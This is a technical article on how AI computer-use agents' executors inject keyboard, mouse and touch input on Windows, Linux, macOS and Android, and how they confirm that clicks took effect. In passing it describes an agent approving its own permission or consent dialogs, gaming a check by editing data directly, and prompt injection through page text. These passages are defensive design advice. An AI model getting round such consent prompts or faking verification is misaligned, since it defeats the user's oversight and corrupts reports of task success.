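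Playwright goes further and checks the target during the click itself. Code in the page intercepts each mouse event and lets it through only if it is about to reach the intended element. According to the project's *Commit Graph*, a record of code changes, the developer Dmitry Gozman added this to catch elements that move after the tool has worked out where to click. In one test in Microsoft's *hit target.spec*, a button jumps 100 pixels to the side when the pointer arrives. The first attempt moves the pointer but doesn't click, and the second clicks the button in its new position. The *Commit Graph* also shows that in June 2022 Gozman restored an older check that runs before the click, because it covers some cases with embedded frames.

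This nearly eliminates the gap when checking which element will receive a click, but not when checking a price that could change at the last moment. It also requires code inside the page, and an executor usually can't add code to a desktop program. Jiang and colleagues propose two new browser features that would go further. One would briefly freeze the part of the page the agent is about to use. The other would let the agent submit a condition with its action, and the browser would carry out the action only if the condition still held.

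Even with no gap between the check and the click, an unchanged screen wouldn't guarantee the right result. If the model mistakes Delete for Save, the two screenshots can still match, and the executor deletes the record. If the model chooses correctly, the server may still reject the phone number, or the connection may drop before the form is saved. The executor can detect these failures only by testing a postcondition after the click. For a payment or a deletion, it needs both checks, because testing a postcondition can detect a mistake but can't undo it.

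## What the operating system permits and what it reports back

After an input passes the executor's checks, the executor calls an operating system function to send it. The operating system applies its own rules about which programs may inject input, and it may return an acknowledgement that it has accepted the input for sending. Windows, Linux, macOS and Android differ in these rules and acknowledgements, which their designers mostly intended for screen readers, remote-control software and test tools rather than AI agents.

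### Integrity levels on Windows

Windows gives each running program an integrity level, a rank that limits what the program can do to others. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* lists four levels: low, medium, high and system. Most programs run at medium, while those that a user starts with administrator rights run at high. A program can inject input into another program only if its own level is at least as high:

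level(sender) ≥ level(receiver)

An executor at medium can therefore click in some windows but not in others:

| On the screen | Level | Can the executor click in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Medium | Yes |
| Browser with the user's bank open | Medium | Yes |
| Installer running as administrator | High | No |
| Dialog asking the user to approve administrator rights | Above medium | No |

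The last row matters most for agents. According to Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies*, the consent dialog runs at a higher level so that malicious software can't simulate the user's approval. The same protection, which the logon screen also has, stops an agent from approving its own request for administrator rights.

Microsoft makes an exception for assistive technology, such as screen readers, that has to reach protected windows. The developer sets `uiAccess="true"` in the program's manifest, signs the program digitally and installs it in a secure folder such as Program Files. The setting is off by default. If an administrator starts the program, it runs at high integrity and can control other programs at that level. If a standard user starts it, it runs slightly above medium integrity and still can't control programs running as administrator. Microsoft tells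 developers to use the setting only for assistive technology, which excludes most executors.

Integrity levels don't separate programs that run at the same level. The customer database and the browser both run at medium integrity, so Windows treats a click on Save in the database the same as a click on a bank's Transfer button in the browser.

### What `SendInput` returns

An executor on Windows can send keys and clicks with the function `SendInput`. The function takes a list of events and returns the number it inserted into the keyboard or mouse input stream, according to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*. Ctrl+S takes four events: press Ctrl, press S, release S, release Ctrl. A return value of 4 means that all four were inserted. If the function returned 2, Ctrl and S would probably still be down.

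No other input can come between the events of a single call, so a user typing at the same moment can't break up the combination. But `SendInput` doesn't release keys that are already down. If the user is holding Shift, the program receives Ctrl+Shift+S, which often opens a "Save as" dialog instead of saving, and `SendInput` still returns 4. Microsoft recommends checking the keyboard's state before sending.

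Raymond Chen, a developer at Microsoft, explains in *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* why `SendInput` can't report more. A reader had asked how the function worked internally because he wanted to send input without moving the focus, so that several people could control different applications on one computer at the same time. Chen replied that `SendInput` works at the bottom of the input stack, where the keyboard and mouse drivers also report user input. Much higher levels of Windows then work out which window is under the pointer and should receive the click, and `SendInput` has no information about that decision.

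For the same reason, `SendInput` has no argument for a target application, so the executor has to enforce any limit by application itself.

The return value is even less helpful when the integrity rule blocks an input. Microsoft says that `SendInput` fails, but that neither its return value nor `GetLastError`, which normally gives the reason for a failure, identifies the rule as the cause. If the agent tries to click Next in an installer running as administrator, the executor can't learn from `SendInput` that the installer's integrity level is too high, so the model may try the same click again at slightly different coordinates.

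Other problems can look the same. Microsoft's *UIPI issues with UI and browser automation actions* lists several causes for a single error message that input was "not sent successfully". The desktop may be locked, a consent dialog may be open, a remote desktop window may be minimised, or the target program may be running as administrator. The integrity rule appears in the message only as part of the most common reason.

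Sometimes input fails without an error. *SendInput doesn't work but it doesn't return an error* (Campos Magencio) describes a customer whose program tried to send input to the Windows logon desktop. `SendInput` returned successfully but did nothing, because the program lacked an access right for that desktop. The input worked once the program requested the right.

An executor should therefore treat a low count as a failure of unknown cause. It can narrow down the cause by checking whether the desktop is locked and whether the target program has a higher integrity level. A full count confirms only that the events entered the stream.

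Some remedies for blocked input weaken security more than others. Microsoft suggests running the target program without administrator rights, which is a good solution if the program works without them. It also suggests temporarily lowering the setting that controls consent dialogs. With an AI agent, this could remove the only step at which a person would have to approve a change to the system. Running the executor as administrator would be even worse, because the agent could then click in every other program running as administrator.

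### Touch input on Windows

Windows has a separate function for touch, `InjectTouchInput`. The executor describes a gesture as a series of frames, each with the position and state of every finger on the screen. A long press at 540, 1200 works like this:

1. The first frame puts a finger down at 540, 1200.
2. Further frames report the finger at the same position for as long as the press should last. Without them, Windows may cancel the input.
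3. The last frame lifts the finger. Its position has to match that of the previous frame, or the call fails and Windows cancels all active touches.

For each frame, `InjectTouchInput` returns zero if it fails and a nonzero value if it succeeds. `GetLastError` can help explain a failure here, unlike when the integrity rule blocks input. According to Microsoft's *InjectTouchInput function (winuser.h)*, one code means that a frame is invalid, for example because the finger changed position as it lifted. Another can mean that two frames were less than 0.1 milliseconds apart, in which case the executor should send the second one again.

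These errors concern the form of the gesture, not its effect. Microsoft's *Notes on the touch injection API (Windows 8 touchpads)* warns that an application may treat the same slide of a finger as a pan, a drag or something else. A valid swipe meant to scroll a list of customers could therefore move an entry instead. Microsoft notes that turning the mouse wheel scrolls by default, so an executor should use the wheel when both options are available. The note dates from Windows 8, but the response to a touch still depends on the application.

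### The Remote Desktop portal on Linux

Linux comes closest to an allowlist of input types. On many current desktops, a program requests permission to inject input through the Remote Desktop portal. This portal is a system service from the project behind Flatpak, a format for distributing Linux applications. According to Flatpak's *Remote Desktop*, a session starts in four steps.

1. The executor calls `CreateSession`.
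2. It calls `SelectDevices` to request the kinds of device it wants to simulate.
3. It calls `Start`. The portal typically opens a dialog in which the user chooses what to share.
4. The portal returns the devices that the user selected, and the executor can begin to send input.

The request is a single number. Flatpak assigns 1 to the keyboard, 2 to the pointer and 4 to the touchscreen, and the executor adds up the values of the devices it wants:

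types = 1 × keyboard + 2 × pointer + 4 × touchscreen

The executor requests devices by adding their values, which are 1 for the keyboard, 2 for the pointer and 4 for the touchscreen. A sum of 3 means keyboard and pointer, 6 means pointer and touchscreen, and 7 means all three. Each combination has a different sum.

If the executor leaves out the `types` field, it requests all three devices. This is the opposite of a deny-all default, although the user can still select fewer in the dialog. The customer form needs only clicks and typed text, so its executor should set `types` to 3, for keyboard and pointer.

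The executor also has to check the number that `Start` returns. If it requested 3 (keyboard and pointer) and the user shared only the pointer, `Start` returns 2. An executor that ignored this could select the old phone number and then fail to type the new one. It is safer to send no input unless the user has shared every device the task needs.

libei, a Linux library for sending simulated input, includes a helper called oeffis that communicates with the portal. The oeffis constant `OEFFIS_DEVICE_ALL_DEVICES` was meant to request every device, but it sent the value 0. The portal correctly treated this as a request for no devices, since 0 is the sum of no device types. Hutterer's fix, in *oeffis*, omits the `types` field when a program wants every device.

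That mistake was fairly harmless because the program got too little access and somebody noticed. A developer who made the reverse mistake, omitting the field and thinking this requested nothing, would actually request access to the keyboard, pointer and touchscreen. The agent would work normally, and only an attentive user would object to the extra devices in the dialog.

By default, permission ends with the session. An executor can request permission that lasts as long as the application runs, or until the user revokes it. The portal then returns a single-use token for restoring the session. An unattended agent may need this token, since nobody is there to answer the dialog. If the portal can't restore the session, for instance because a monitor is missing, it shows the dialog again and the agent has to wait. An executor should not open more sessions at the agent's request, because an agent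 that already controls the pointer may be able to click through the next dialog itself.

### What the portal enforces and reports

An executor can send input through the portal's own functions, such as `NotifyKeyboardKeycode` for a key and `NotifyTouchDown` for the start of a touch. According to Flatpak, a program may call the keyboard functions only if the user has granted keyboard access, and the touch functions only if the user has granted touchscreen access. None of these functions returns a result, so a call that completes without an error shows only that the portal accepted it.

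The keyboard functions also have no argument for a window or application. Keyboard access therefore means every key, in whatever window has focus.

Alternatively, the executor can call `ConnectToEIS` to get a direct input connection, which it uses through libei. Once connected, it must send all input this way. The `Notify` functions then return an error, so an executor that mixed the two methods would lose some clicks but could detect the failures.

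The user's device selection also has to apply to the direct libei connection. GNOME's *Multi EIS in remote desktop and PW stream integration*, a change to the software behind the GNOME desktop, includes a fix that "makes sure the device selection done in the portal is respected". This suggests that libei connections on GNOME may previously have offered devices the user had not selected. An operator who relies on the selection can test it by sharing only the pointer and having the executor press a key, which should have no effect.

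X11, the older display system that some Linux computers still use, has no comparable dialog. A program that can connect to the display can normally inject keys and clicks through the XTEST extension, as tools such as `xdotool` do. X11 has no separate permission for the keyboard or the pointer. The practical alternative is to give the agent its own display in a container or virtual machine, with only the applications it needs.

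### Event posting on macOS

According to Apple, when a user physically clicks on a Mac, the device driver puts a low-level event in the queue of the window server, the system program that manages windows. The window server turns it into a Quartz event, adds information to it and sends it to the target program. An executor can insert its own Quartz event partway along this route with the function `CGEvent.post`.

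Apple's *post(tap:)* shows that the function has no return value, so the executor can't learn from the call that it lacks permission. Any "OK" the executor sends to the model comes from the executor's own code, not from macOS.

The event passes through any event taps at the point of insertion. These hooks let other programs monitor input and, in some cases, change or discard it. A utility that swaps two modifier keys could therefore turn the agent's Command+S into a different combination.

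macOS distinguishes three privileges related to input. Quinn, a support engineer at Apple, lists them in *Clipboard manager rejected under Guideline 2.4.5 for using CGEvent.post*, a thread on Apple's developer forum:

| Privilege | What a program can do | Entry in System Settings |
|---|---|---|
| PostEvent | Send input | Accessibility |
| ListenEvent | Monitor input across the system | Input Monitoring |
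| Accessibility | Examine the interface of other applications, among many other things | Accessibility |

Sending input and examining other applications share an entry in the Accessibility list, which Quinn calls a source of confusion. A user can't tell from the list whether a program only sends clicks or can also read the contents of other windows. An executor that works from screenshots alone needs PostEvent to click, while one that looks up a button in the accessibility tree before clicking needs the broader Accessibility privilege.

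The thread began with a clipboard-history app that only needed to press Command+V to paste an entry the user had chosen. macOS has no permission for a single key combination, so the developer had to ask users for the general right to send input. According to the developer, Apple's reviewers rejected the app twice for using accessibility features for something other than accessibility, although it used only event posting. Quinn couldn't comment on the reviewers' decision but confirmed that event posting is technically compatible with the sandbox that Apple requires for apps in its store.

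An executor can check for permission before it starts. In *Programmatically press "delete" or "cmd + v" in sandboxed app*, Quinn points developers to `CGRequestPostEventAccess`, which asks the user for permission, and `CGPreflightPostEventAccess`, which checks for it. However, a developer in the thread *macOS application hangs if accessibility changed while using CGEventTap* reports that the check's result doesn't update while a program is running. If this is still the case, the check could still return "yes" after the user withdraws permission mid-task. One developer's experience isn't strong evidence, but restarting the executor before each task is an easy precaution.

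### Gestures on Android

An ordinary Android app can send taps and swipes to other apps through an accessibility service, a background program intended to help people with disabilities use the device. Only the user can turn on such a service, in the settings. The developer must also declare the `canPerformGestures` property for the service to send gestures.

The service describes a gesture as one or more strokes, with positions in pixels and times in milliseconds, as Google's *GestureDescription* explains. The service then passes the gesture to `dispatchGesture` and can get two replies:

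- The function returns `true` if it dispatched the gesture and `false` if it didn't.
- Later, Android calls either `onCompleted` or `onCancelled` in the service, depending on how the gesture ended.

An executor that replies "OK" as soon as it gets `true` may be too early, because Android can still cancel the gesture. It should wait for the second reply, which Android sends only if the service supplies a callback object. The sample code for a tap in Google's *AccessibilityService* omits this object, so a developer who copied it would not learn about cancelled taps.

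Dispatching a gesture cancels any gesture already in progress, whether it came from the user, the same service or another service. If a model requests three swipes in one response and the executor dispatches them without waiting, each swipe may cancel the one before it. The executor can prevent this by waiting for `onCompleted` before dispatching the next swipe. An agent's tap can also interrupt a user who is scrolling.

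`onCompleted` is a stronger acknowledgement than anything `SendInput` returns, but it covers only the gesture, not its effect. Google's *GestureResultCallback* describes it as a report that the gesture "has completed successfully", which can be true of a tap on empty background or a tap on Delete.

The `canPerformGestures` property is a weak limit on what a service can do. A service without it may still be able to activate a button directly through the accessibility action `ACTION_CLICK`. Google recommends sending a tap only as a fallback for the many apps that don't support this action properly. A service can also go back, return to the home screen or lock the phone through `performGlobalAction`. The developer declares the properties, and the user turns on the service as a whole.

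### Google's policy on autonomous apps

For apps on Google Play, the store's rules are stricter than the operating system's. Google prohibits any use of the accessibility interface that lets an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions", which describes a computer-use agent fairly exactly. Google still permits automation that follows a fixed script written by a person.

Google (2025) presented the wording as a clarification of existing rules, effective from 28 January 2026. It said such apps can change a user's settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. Those are reasonable concerns about a permission this broad. But the policy applies to apps in Google's store and Android itself does not enforce it, so an app from elsewhere can still dispatch gestures once the user has turned on its service.

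MITRE's *Input Injection*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, recommends that organisations configure the phones they manage to allow accessibility features only for approved apps. This allowlist covers apps rather than input types, so an approved executor can use every input type that its service supports.

### Injection by Android's system software

Android also has a more powerful method, reserved for system software and testing, that lets a program insert keys and touches directly. The program needs `INJECT_EVENTS`, a signature permission that Android grants only to software signed with the same certificate as the system.

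Android used to let any app call the injection function, as long as the input went to one of the app's own windows. Google's *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission* stopped ordinary apps from doing this. The system and the shell, Android's command line, have the permission, so a computer connected to the phone can still inject input with the command `adb shell input` if the phone's owner has turned on debugging.

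An executor that runs on a connected computer can use this command without installing an accessibility service on the phone. That is convenient for testing, but the agent itself should not be able to run `adb` commands, just as it should not have access to any other terminal.

Google's change also added a targeted mode, in which an injection succeeds only if the window that would receive it belongs to a particular app. On other systems, executors have to build similar application limits themselves. Android uses the targeted mode for tests that should affect only their own app. Input from `UiAutomation`, the interface for tests that span several apps, can reach all windows, including system windows.

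Android's internal result codes are more specific than the replies most programs see. In the e Foundation's published copy of the source code, one code means that the injection succeeded, another that the event would have reached the wrong window, and a third that no window was available. `injectInputEvent`, the function in Google's *UiAutomation*, is documented as returning only `true` if the injection succeeded. Even the most detailed codes describe delivery to a window, not what the app did with the event.

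Google has also worked on separating keyboard input from touch input. Jimmy's *Add INJECT_KEY_EVENTS permission* adds a permission to create a virtual keyboard without access to touch. According to its description, key events may go to any window, and third-party applications can't use the permission. It is also behind a feature flag, a switch that keeps unfinished features off. The permission would allow finer limits on system software, but not on an ordinary developer's agent.

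### Why the system's permission can't replace an allowlist

The platforms differ most in how they grant access and least in what they confirm afterwards:

| Platform | Can the user grant input types separately? | Default | What a successful acknowledgement proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, keyboard and mouse | No | A program can inject into others at its own integrity level or lower | The events entered the input stream |
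| Windows, touch | No | A program can inject touches after an initialisation call | Windows accepted the frame |
| Linux, Remote Desktop portal | Yes: keyboard, pointer and touchscreen | No access until the user agrees, but a request without `types` covers all three | The portal accepted the call |
| macOS, event posting | No | No access until the user agrees | Nothing, because the function returns no value |
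| Android, accessibility service | No, the user turns on the whole service | Off | `true`: Android dispatched the gesture; `onCompleted`: the gesture ran to its end |
| Android, direct injection | No | Only system software and the shell have access | Android injected the event |

Even on Linux, the permission allows much more than the task needs. With the value 3, which the customer form requires, the executor can send all 13 input types in Anthropic's toolset, including drags and key combinations, to any window that accepts them. The portal can't limit text to 20 characters or allow Ctrl+C while blocking Ctrl+V.

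A system permission also applies to a whole program, whereas an allowlist applies to one agent and its task. Suppose one executor serves two agents, one that scrolls through sales reports and another that edits customer records. The operating system allows both agents the same inputs because they act through the same program. Only the executor can identify which agent made a request.

Other code may share the permission. If a developer starts a Python executor from a terminal on a Mac, macOS usually assigns the permission to the terminal application. Any other script run from that terminal can then send clicks, including one the agent has written. Packaging the executor as a separate application avoids this. The agent's own scripts should run under a different user account or in a virtual machine.

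The system's permission is still worth restricting, because it applies even when the executor has a bug. Google's sample executor, for instance, presses extra keys when it handles a `type` request. An agent that only needs to click through a slideshow on Linux could run in a session with the value 2, and the portal would block those key presses. The agent could still enter text with an on-screen keyboard.

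## Checking that an input had its intended effect

When the agent clicks Save in the customer form, the operating system can report at most that it delivered the click. To find out whether the database now holds the new phone number, the executor needs a precise statement of the expected result and a source to check it against.

### Writing a postcondition

Computer scientists describe the intended effect of an instruction with a notation that goes back to Tony Hoare's work on program verification in 1969:

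{P} action {Q}

P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. The line means that if P is true before the action, Q is true after it. For the customer form, it could be:

{record 4711 is open and its phone field contains the new number} click Save {the database has the new number in record 4711}

Hoare used such statements to prove programs correct from their code. An executor usually can't see the application's code, and a server may reject a number for reasons the form doesn't show. The executor therefore has to test Q each time it performs the action.

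A useful postcondition is false before the action. "The form shows no error message" is true before the agent clicks Save and stays true if the click misses, so on its own it is weak evidence that the click worked.

The state before an action matters too. Cua's *Modality Test Suite & Harnesses* describes a mistake in an automated test of whether Cua's driver could operate an application in the background without bringing its window to the front. The test checked which window was in front after each of eight actions. For a Windows program built with Electron, a toolkit that makes desktop programs out of web pages, it reported that seven of the eight actions had brought the window forward. But the test did not put a different window in front before each action. Once the program had come to the front, it stayed there, and the test counted every later action as having brought it forward. When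 Cua changed the test to bring Microsoft Paint to the front before each action, the count fell from seven to zero.

Q can also require some things to stay the same. In Cua's background tests, an action passes only if the application's state changed while the focus, the window order and the pointer did not. For the customer form, Q could require every other field in record 4711 to keep its old value. Otherwise, an agent that saved the right number but accidentally deleted the customer's comment would pass.

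### Five claims about one click

"The click worked" can mean five different things, and each can be false even if the one before it is true:

| Claim | How it can be false for the click on Save |
|---|---|
| The operating system accepted the input | The executor lacks permission to send clicks |
| The input reached the intended window | Another window covers the button |
| The control responded | The Save button is disabled |
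| The application changed its state | The program rejects the number as too short |
| The application saved the change | The connection drops before the server stores the number |

Cua's tests on commercial software produced several of these failures. In one, about eight windows overlapped in Finder, the Mac's file manager. The driver clicked where a screenshot of one window showed the right file, but a different Finder window was on top at that point and received the click. The screenshot showed only the intended window, so the overlap wasn't visible in it.

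In another case, the input reached the right window but the wrong element. Programs built with the GTK4 toolkit on Linux place a text label inside each button, and the two have almost the same outline. The driver picked the label, which does nothing when activated, and still reported success. Cua then changed the driver to prefer elements that respond when activated.

The driver wrote text into a search field in the Mac's System Settings. The text appeared, but the search never ran.

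The executor doesn't have to establish all five claims for every input. After clicking into the phone number field, it only has to confirm that the field has focus, and after typing, that the field contains the new number. Only the click on Save requires evidence that the application stored anything.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | Strongest claim it normally supports | How it can mislead |
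|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The system accepted the input | A click on empty background also returns "OK" |
| Screen comparison | The control responded | A notification changes the screen at the same moment |
| Accessibility tree | The control responded, and sometimes the application changed its state | A search field contains the text, but no search has run |
| Web page structure | The page changed its state | The page shows a number that the server later rejects |
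| Separate query to the application | The application changed its state, or saved the change if the query reads stored data | The answer comes from temporary memory |
| Saved file or database | The application saved the change | The value was already there before the input |

**Screen comparison** works in any application because it needs only screenshots from before and after the input. A difference between them shows that something happened, but not what. Identical screenshots are fairly good evidence that the input failed, if it should have had a visible effect. A model can also judge the result from the second screenshot, but it sometimes makes mistakes.

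The accessibility tree gives exact values, so ordinary code can compare the phone number field with the requested number digit by digit. Cua Driver makes this kind of check for some inputs and reports the result in an `effect` field. Cua lists five possible values: `confirmed`, `unverifiable`, `suspected_noop` (the input probably did nothing), `partial` and `refused`. The driver returns `confirmed` only after reading the result back through the accessibility interface.

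Reading a value back isn't always reliable, because some applications return a value that they haven't applied. In one of Cua's tests on a Mac, the driver set the value of a text field on a web page through the accessibility interface. The page never received the event that normally signals typing, so its own copy of the text didn't change. The driver reports such cases as `unverifiable`. On Linux, the driver can verify text that it inserts through the accessibility interface, but not the same text sent as keystrokes.

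Some results don't appear in the accessibility tree. Cua suggests that new users start by having an agent compute 6 × 7 in Calculator and verify that the display shows 42. In its own tests, Cua found that the Mac's Calculator has labelled keys but no accessible element for the result, so the agent has to read the display from a screenshot.

Where the tree is reliable, checking it can reduce calls to a vision model. *SenseAct* describes an agent that tests the state of controls with fixed rules and calls the model only if a control doesn't change as expected. This reduced model calls by 14.49% on DroidTask and 30.55% on AndroidLab, two benchmarks for Android agents, and the agent also completed more tasks.

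The structure of a web page includes content outside the visible area, which a screenshot lacks. But many pages display a change before the server has accepted it. Reloading the page is therefore a better test than reading it right after the agent's edit, because the browser fetches the record again.

A separate query to the application's database, API or files doesn't depend on what the screen shows, so it is usually the best evidence that an important change was made. The program making the query should have read-only access, and the agent should be able to change the data only through its simulated input. If the agent could edit the data directly, it could make the check succeed even though the input had failed. If the application can't be queried this way, closing and reopening the record is a reasonable substitute.

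### Cua's test with a random value

Cua's *Verify a desktop action* provides a small working example of a separate query. A test server on the developer's own computer opens a web page with a single text field. The server also has an endpoint, an address where other programs can ask for information, called `/state`. The test then runs as follows:

1. The program starts Cua Driver and captures the desktop.
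2. It generates a random value, such as `cua-2ca7d7cc81`.
3. It types the value into the page with `type_text` and submits it with `press_key`.
4. It asks the `/state` endpoint repeatedly whether that exact value has arrived.
5. Once the value appears, the program captures the desktop again and reports success.

In the notation above, Q is "the endpoint returns `cua-2ca7d7cc81`". Q was almost certainly false before the input, because the value is random and the sample appears to end in ten hexadecimal digits, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations.

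The Calculator task has no such protection. If an earlier run left 42 on the display and every key press in the next run gets lost, the display still shows 42 and the check passes. Choosing the two factors at random would make this much less likely.

The endpoint matters because its result doesn't depend on the driver. If the program relied only on the driver to report whether typing had succeeded, a mistake in the driver could affect both the input and the check. Cua's test suite had a similar problem. On Macs with high-resolution displays, a screenshot has twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system for clicks, and Cua Driver converted positions on the full desktop incorrectly. The tests missed the error because they used hand-measured positions and their own conversion, which relied on the same assumption as the driver's. A newer test exposed the error by taking a position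 directly from the screenshot that an agent would receive, clicking there and checking for a change in the target application.

Cua's example is easier than most real tasks. The page contains one field, which has focus from the start, and the developer controls the server. The endpoint also shows only that the value arrived, not that a real application would have stored it permanently. And an agent can't put a random value into a customer's phone number field, so it needs another way to recognise its own change. It can use the record's modification time and the name of the user who made the change, if the database keeps them.

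### Why a program should not repeat an uncertain input

An input can reach the operating system even if the program that requested it never gets a reply. Cua's example catches the resulting timeout and, before doing anything else, queries the endpoint for the value it tried to type. If the value is there, the input worked despite the timeout. If it isn't, the run ends with an error and the program does not type the value again.

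A payment shows why this caution is necessary. Suppose an agent clicks Pay in a banking program to settle a €500 invoice. The bank receives the order after two seconds, but then the connection drops, and the executor reports a timeout after ten seconds. If the agent clicks Pay again, the supplier receives €1,000 and the user has to ask for €500 back.

The executor should instead look for the invoice number in the account's list of transactions. The invoice number serves the same purpose as Cua's random value, because it distinguishes this payment from any other €500 payment to the same supplier. If the number is listed, the agent can move on. If it isn't, the bank may still be processing the order, so its absence doesn't justify a second click. A person should then decide what to do, unless the bank clearly states that it rejected the payment.

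Repetition is safe for some inputs. An action f is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

Selecting the old phone number and replacing it with the new one is idempotent, as long as the right field still has focus. Adding a line to the customer's comment is not, because a second attempt adds the line again. Clicking a checkbox isn't either, because the second click reverses the first. An executor can avoid this by setting the checkbox to "on" instead of clicking it, if the application supports such an input.

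Cua gives agents the same advice in the driver's skill file, a set of instructions that an agent loads before using a tool. The copy in Tessl's *cua-driver* forbids blindly repeating an action whose result is partial, cancelled or unknown. In Cua's integration with Anthropic's Agent SDK, the executor also labels a timed-out call as unknown and tells the model to inspect the screen before any retry. A model can ignore such instructions, so for payments, deletions and messages, the executor should itself refuse an identical request until new evidence shows what happened to the first.

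Secure-CUA, the browser system that hides untrusted content from the models that act, takes a similar approach. If an operation fails after it starts, it may leave effects that the system can neither confirm nor undo. For instance, typing could fail after selecting the old text but before replacing it. According to Choudhary and colleagues, the runtime then records a possible partial effect, captures a fresh view of the page, and notifies the model that it could not confirm the effect. The model has to assess the current state before choosing its next action.

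The notice has fixed wording and contains nothing from the page. This is a sensible precaution because an error message copied from a web page could carry a prompt injection. The drawback is that the notice directs the model to look again without including what the page reported.

### A missed click in a batch

Anthropic's documentation gives an example of a batch (a response with several actions) that consists of a click at 640, 60, some typed text and a screenshot. In a version for the customer form, the click is meant to select the phone number field, but the model's coordinates are slightly too high, so the focus stays in the comment field from an earlier step.

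| Requested action | What happens | Result returned to the model |
|---|---|---|
| `left_click` at 640, 60 | The click lands on empty background just above the phone number field, and the comment field keeps the focus | "OK" |
| `type` with the new number | The number goes into the customer's comment | "OK" |
| `screenshot` | The executor captures the form | An image |

Anthropic's rule of stopping a batch at the first failure doesn't help here, because the executor detects no failure. In Anthropic's sample code, an action counts as failed only if the program raises an error, for example because it can't capture the screen. A separate sample function rejects coordinates outside the display, but (640, 60) is inside it.

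The model may notice the mistake in the screenshot, but by then the number is already in the comment, and the agent has to remove it without damaging the rest of the text. If the batch had also included a Return keypress, the program might have saved the wrong comment before the model saw the screenshot. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the outcome before continuing.

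A postcondition for the click would stop the batch earlier. The two inputs in the batch depend on each other like this:

{the form is open} click {the phone number field has focus}

{the phone number field has focus} type the number {the phone number field contains the number}

The click's postcondition, that the phone number field has focus, is also the precondition for typing. After the click, the executor can check the accessibility tree to see which control has focus. If it isn't the phone number field, the executor marks the click as failed with `is_error: true`. Anthropic's rule then works as intended, because the executor doesn't type the text and the model receives an error indicating that it has to make a new plan.

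If the tree isn't available, the executor can limit the model to one action per response and return a screenshot after each. This takes longer, but the model has a chance to notice the missed click before it types. Cua Driver's batch function, `run_steps`, can return only the parts of the interface that changed since the last reading. In this example, the list would contain the comment field instead of the phone number field, and that mismatch is harder to overlook than a few extra digits in a screenshot.

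### Effects that are hard to observe

An executor that checks too early can mistake an input that is slow to take effect for one that failed. Some programs wait for a fixed time. Anthropic's sample code pauses for half a second after a click, and UiPath's automation software waits 0.2 seconds before an activity and 0.3 seconds after it by default. Such delays are too short for a slow server and longer than needed for a checkbox that responds at once. Secure-CUA waits for changes on the page to settle before it captures a new view. That works better on pages that load in stages, but the changes may never settle on a page with a rotating advertisement. An executor can avoid this problem by watching only the relevant field.

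Something other than the agent's input can also cause a change. A colleague might correct the same phone number at the same moment, or a routine update might refresh the form. If the executor only compares screenshots, a clock on the screen can make a missed click look successful. If the executor records the relevant value before the input, it can test for the expected change from the old number to the new one. If the record already contains the new number, the agent doesn't need to do anything.

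Many inputs have effects that don't appear on the screen. A click on Save may change a file, send the customer an email or add an entry to a list several pages down. A screenshot of the form can't confirm any of these. The executor could instead read the file, check the sent mail folder or search the list for the entry's number.

Some inputs should change nothing visible, so an unchanged screen is not evidence that they failed. Ctrl+C copies the selected text without altering the page, and saving an unchanged document may produce no message. Tab moves the focus, which may be visible only as a thin outline. Cua's test suite includes Tab but does not check its effect. If confirmation is required, an executor can check which control has focus after Tab, or read the clipboard after Ctrl+C if the policy permits that.

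False success messages are the hardest to detect because they look like the evidence the executor checks for. A web application may display "Saved" as soon as the user clicks, then withdraw the message a few seconds later if the server rejects the change. In Cua's tests of the search field in System Settings, two methods of entering text reported success, but one displayed the text without starting a search, and the other sent keystrokes that the window discarded. An attacker who controls part of a web page can also write "Payment complete" there. A message should therefore count as evidence only if it comes from the application itself, and for an important change the executor should still read the stored record.

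### A polling rule with three outcomes

Instead of waiting for a fixed time, the executor can test the postcondition repeatedly until it gets an answer or reaches a time limit. This is known as polling. The Python function below tests every quarter of a second for up to ten seconds:

```python
import time

def check(read_state, succeeded, rejected, limit=10, interval=0.25):
    deadline = time.monotonic() + limit
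    while True:
        state = read_state()      # None if the source gives no answer
        if state is not None:
            if succeeded(state):
                return "confirmed"
            if rejected(state):
                return "failed"
        if time.monotonic() >= deadline:
            return "unknown"
        time.sleep(interval)
```

For the customer form, `read_state` would fetch record 4711 from the database and any error message from the form. It needs a short time limit of its own, because a query that never returns would otherwise block the function.

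| Outcome | Evidence | What the executor does |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Record 4711 contains the new number | Runs the next action |
| Failed | The form shows an error and the record still has the old number | Returns the error to the model, which can correct the input |
| Unknown | Ten seconds pass without clear evidence either way | Stops the batch and seeks other evidence or asks a person, without repeating the click |

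Suppose the new number reaches the database 1.3 seconds after the click and the queries take almost no time. The function finds the old number at 1.25 seconds and the new one at 1.5, then returns "confirmed". A single check after half a second would have found the old number and might have led the agent to click Save again.

"Failed" requires evidence that the application rejected the input. The absence of the new number isn't enough, because the server may still be processing the save. A program with only two outcomes has to count every slow save as a success or a failure. Counting it as a success hides lost changes, while counting it as a failure risks the repeated payment described above.

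The right time limit depends on the application. If one in 200 normal saves takes longer than ten seconds, a ten-second limit labels 0.5% of successful saves as unknown. A longer limit reduces this share but makes the agent wait longer when an input has been lost.

If the outcome of an input is unknown, the agent may have to plan for two possible states of the same record. Wu and Yang (2026), in *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk of graphical user interface agents*, name belief-state tracking as a direction for future research. This generally means tracking which states are possible and how likely each one is. A simpler precaution is to keep a list of unresolved inputs and not report the task as complete until the list is empty.

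### How silent failures add up

A small failure rate per input becomes a large one over a long task. If each of n inputs fails silently with probability p, and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent whose inputs work 98% of the time (p = 2%) would leave an unnoticed error in about 64% of 50-input tasks (n = 50), since 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Suppose a check catches 90% of the silent failures and the agent repairs each one it catches. The failure rate then drops by a factor of ten, to 0.2% per input, and the probability of at least one failure in 50 inputs is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10%.

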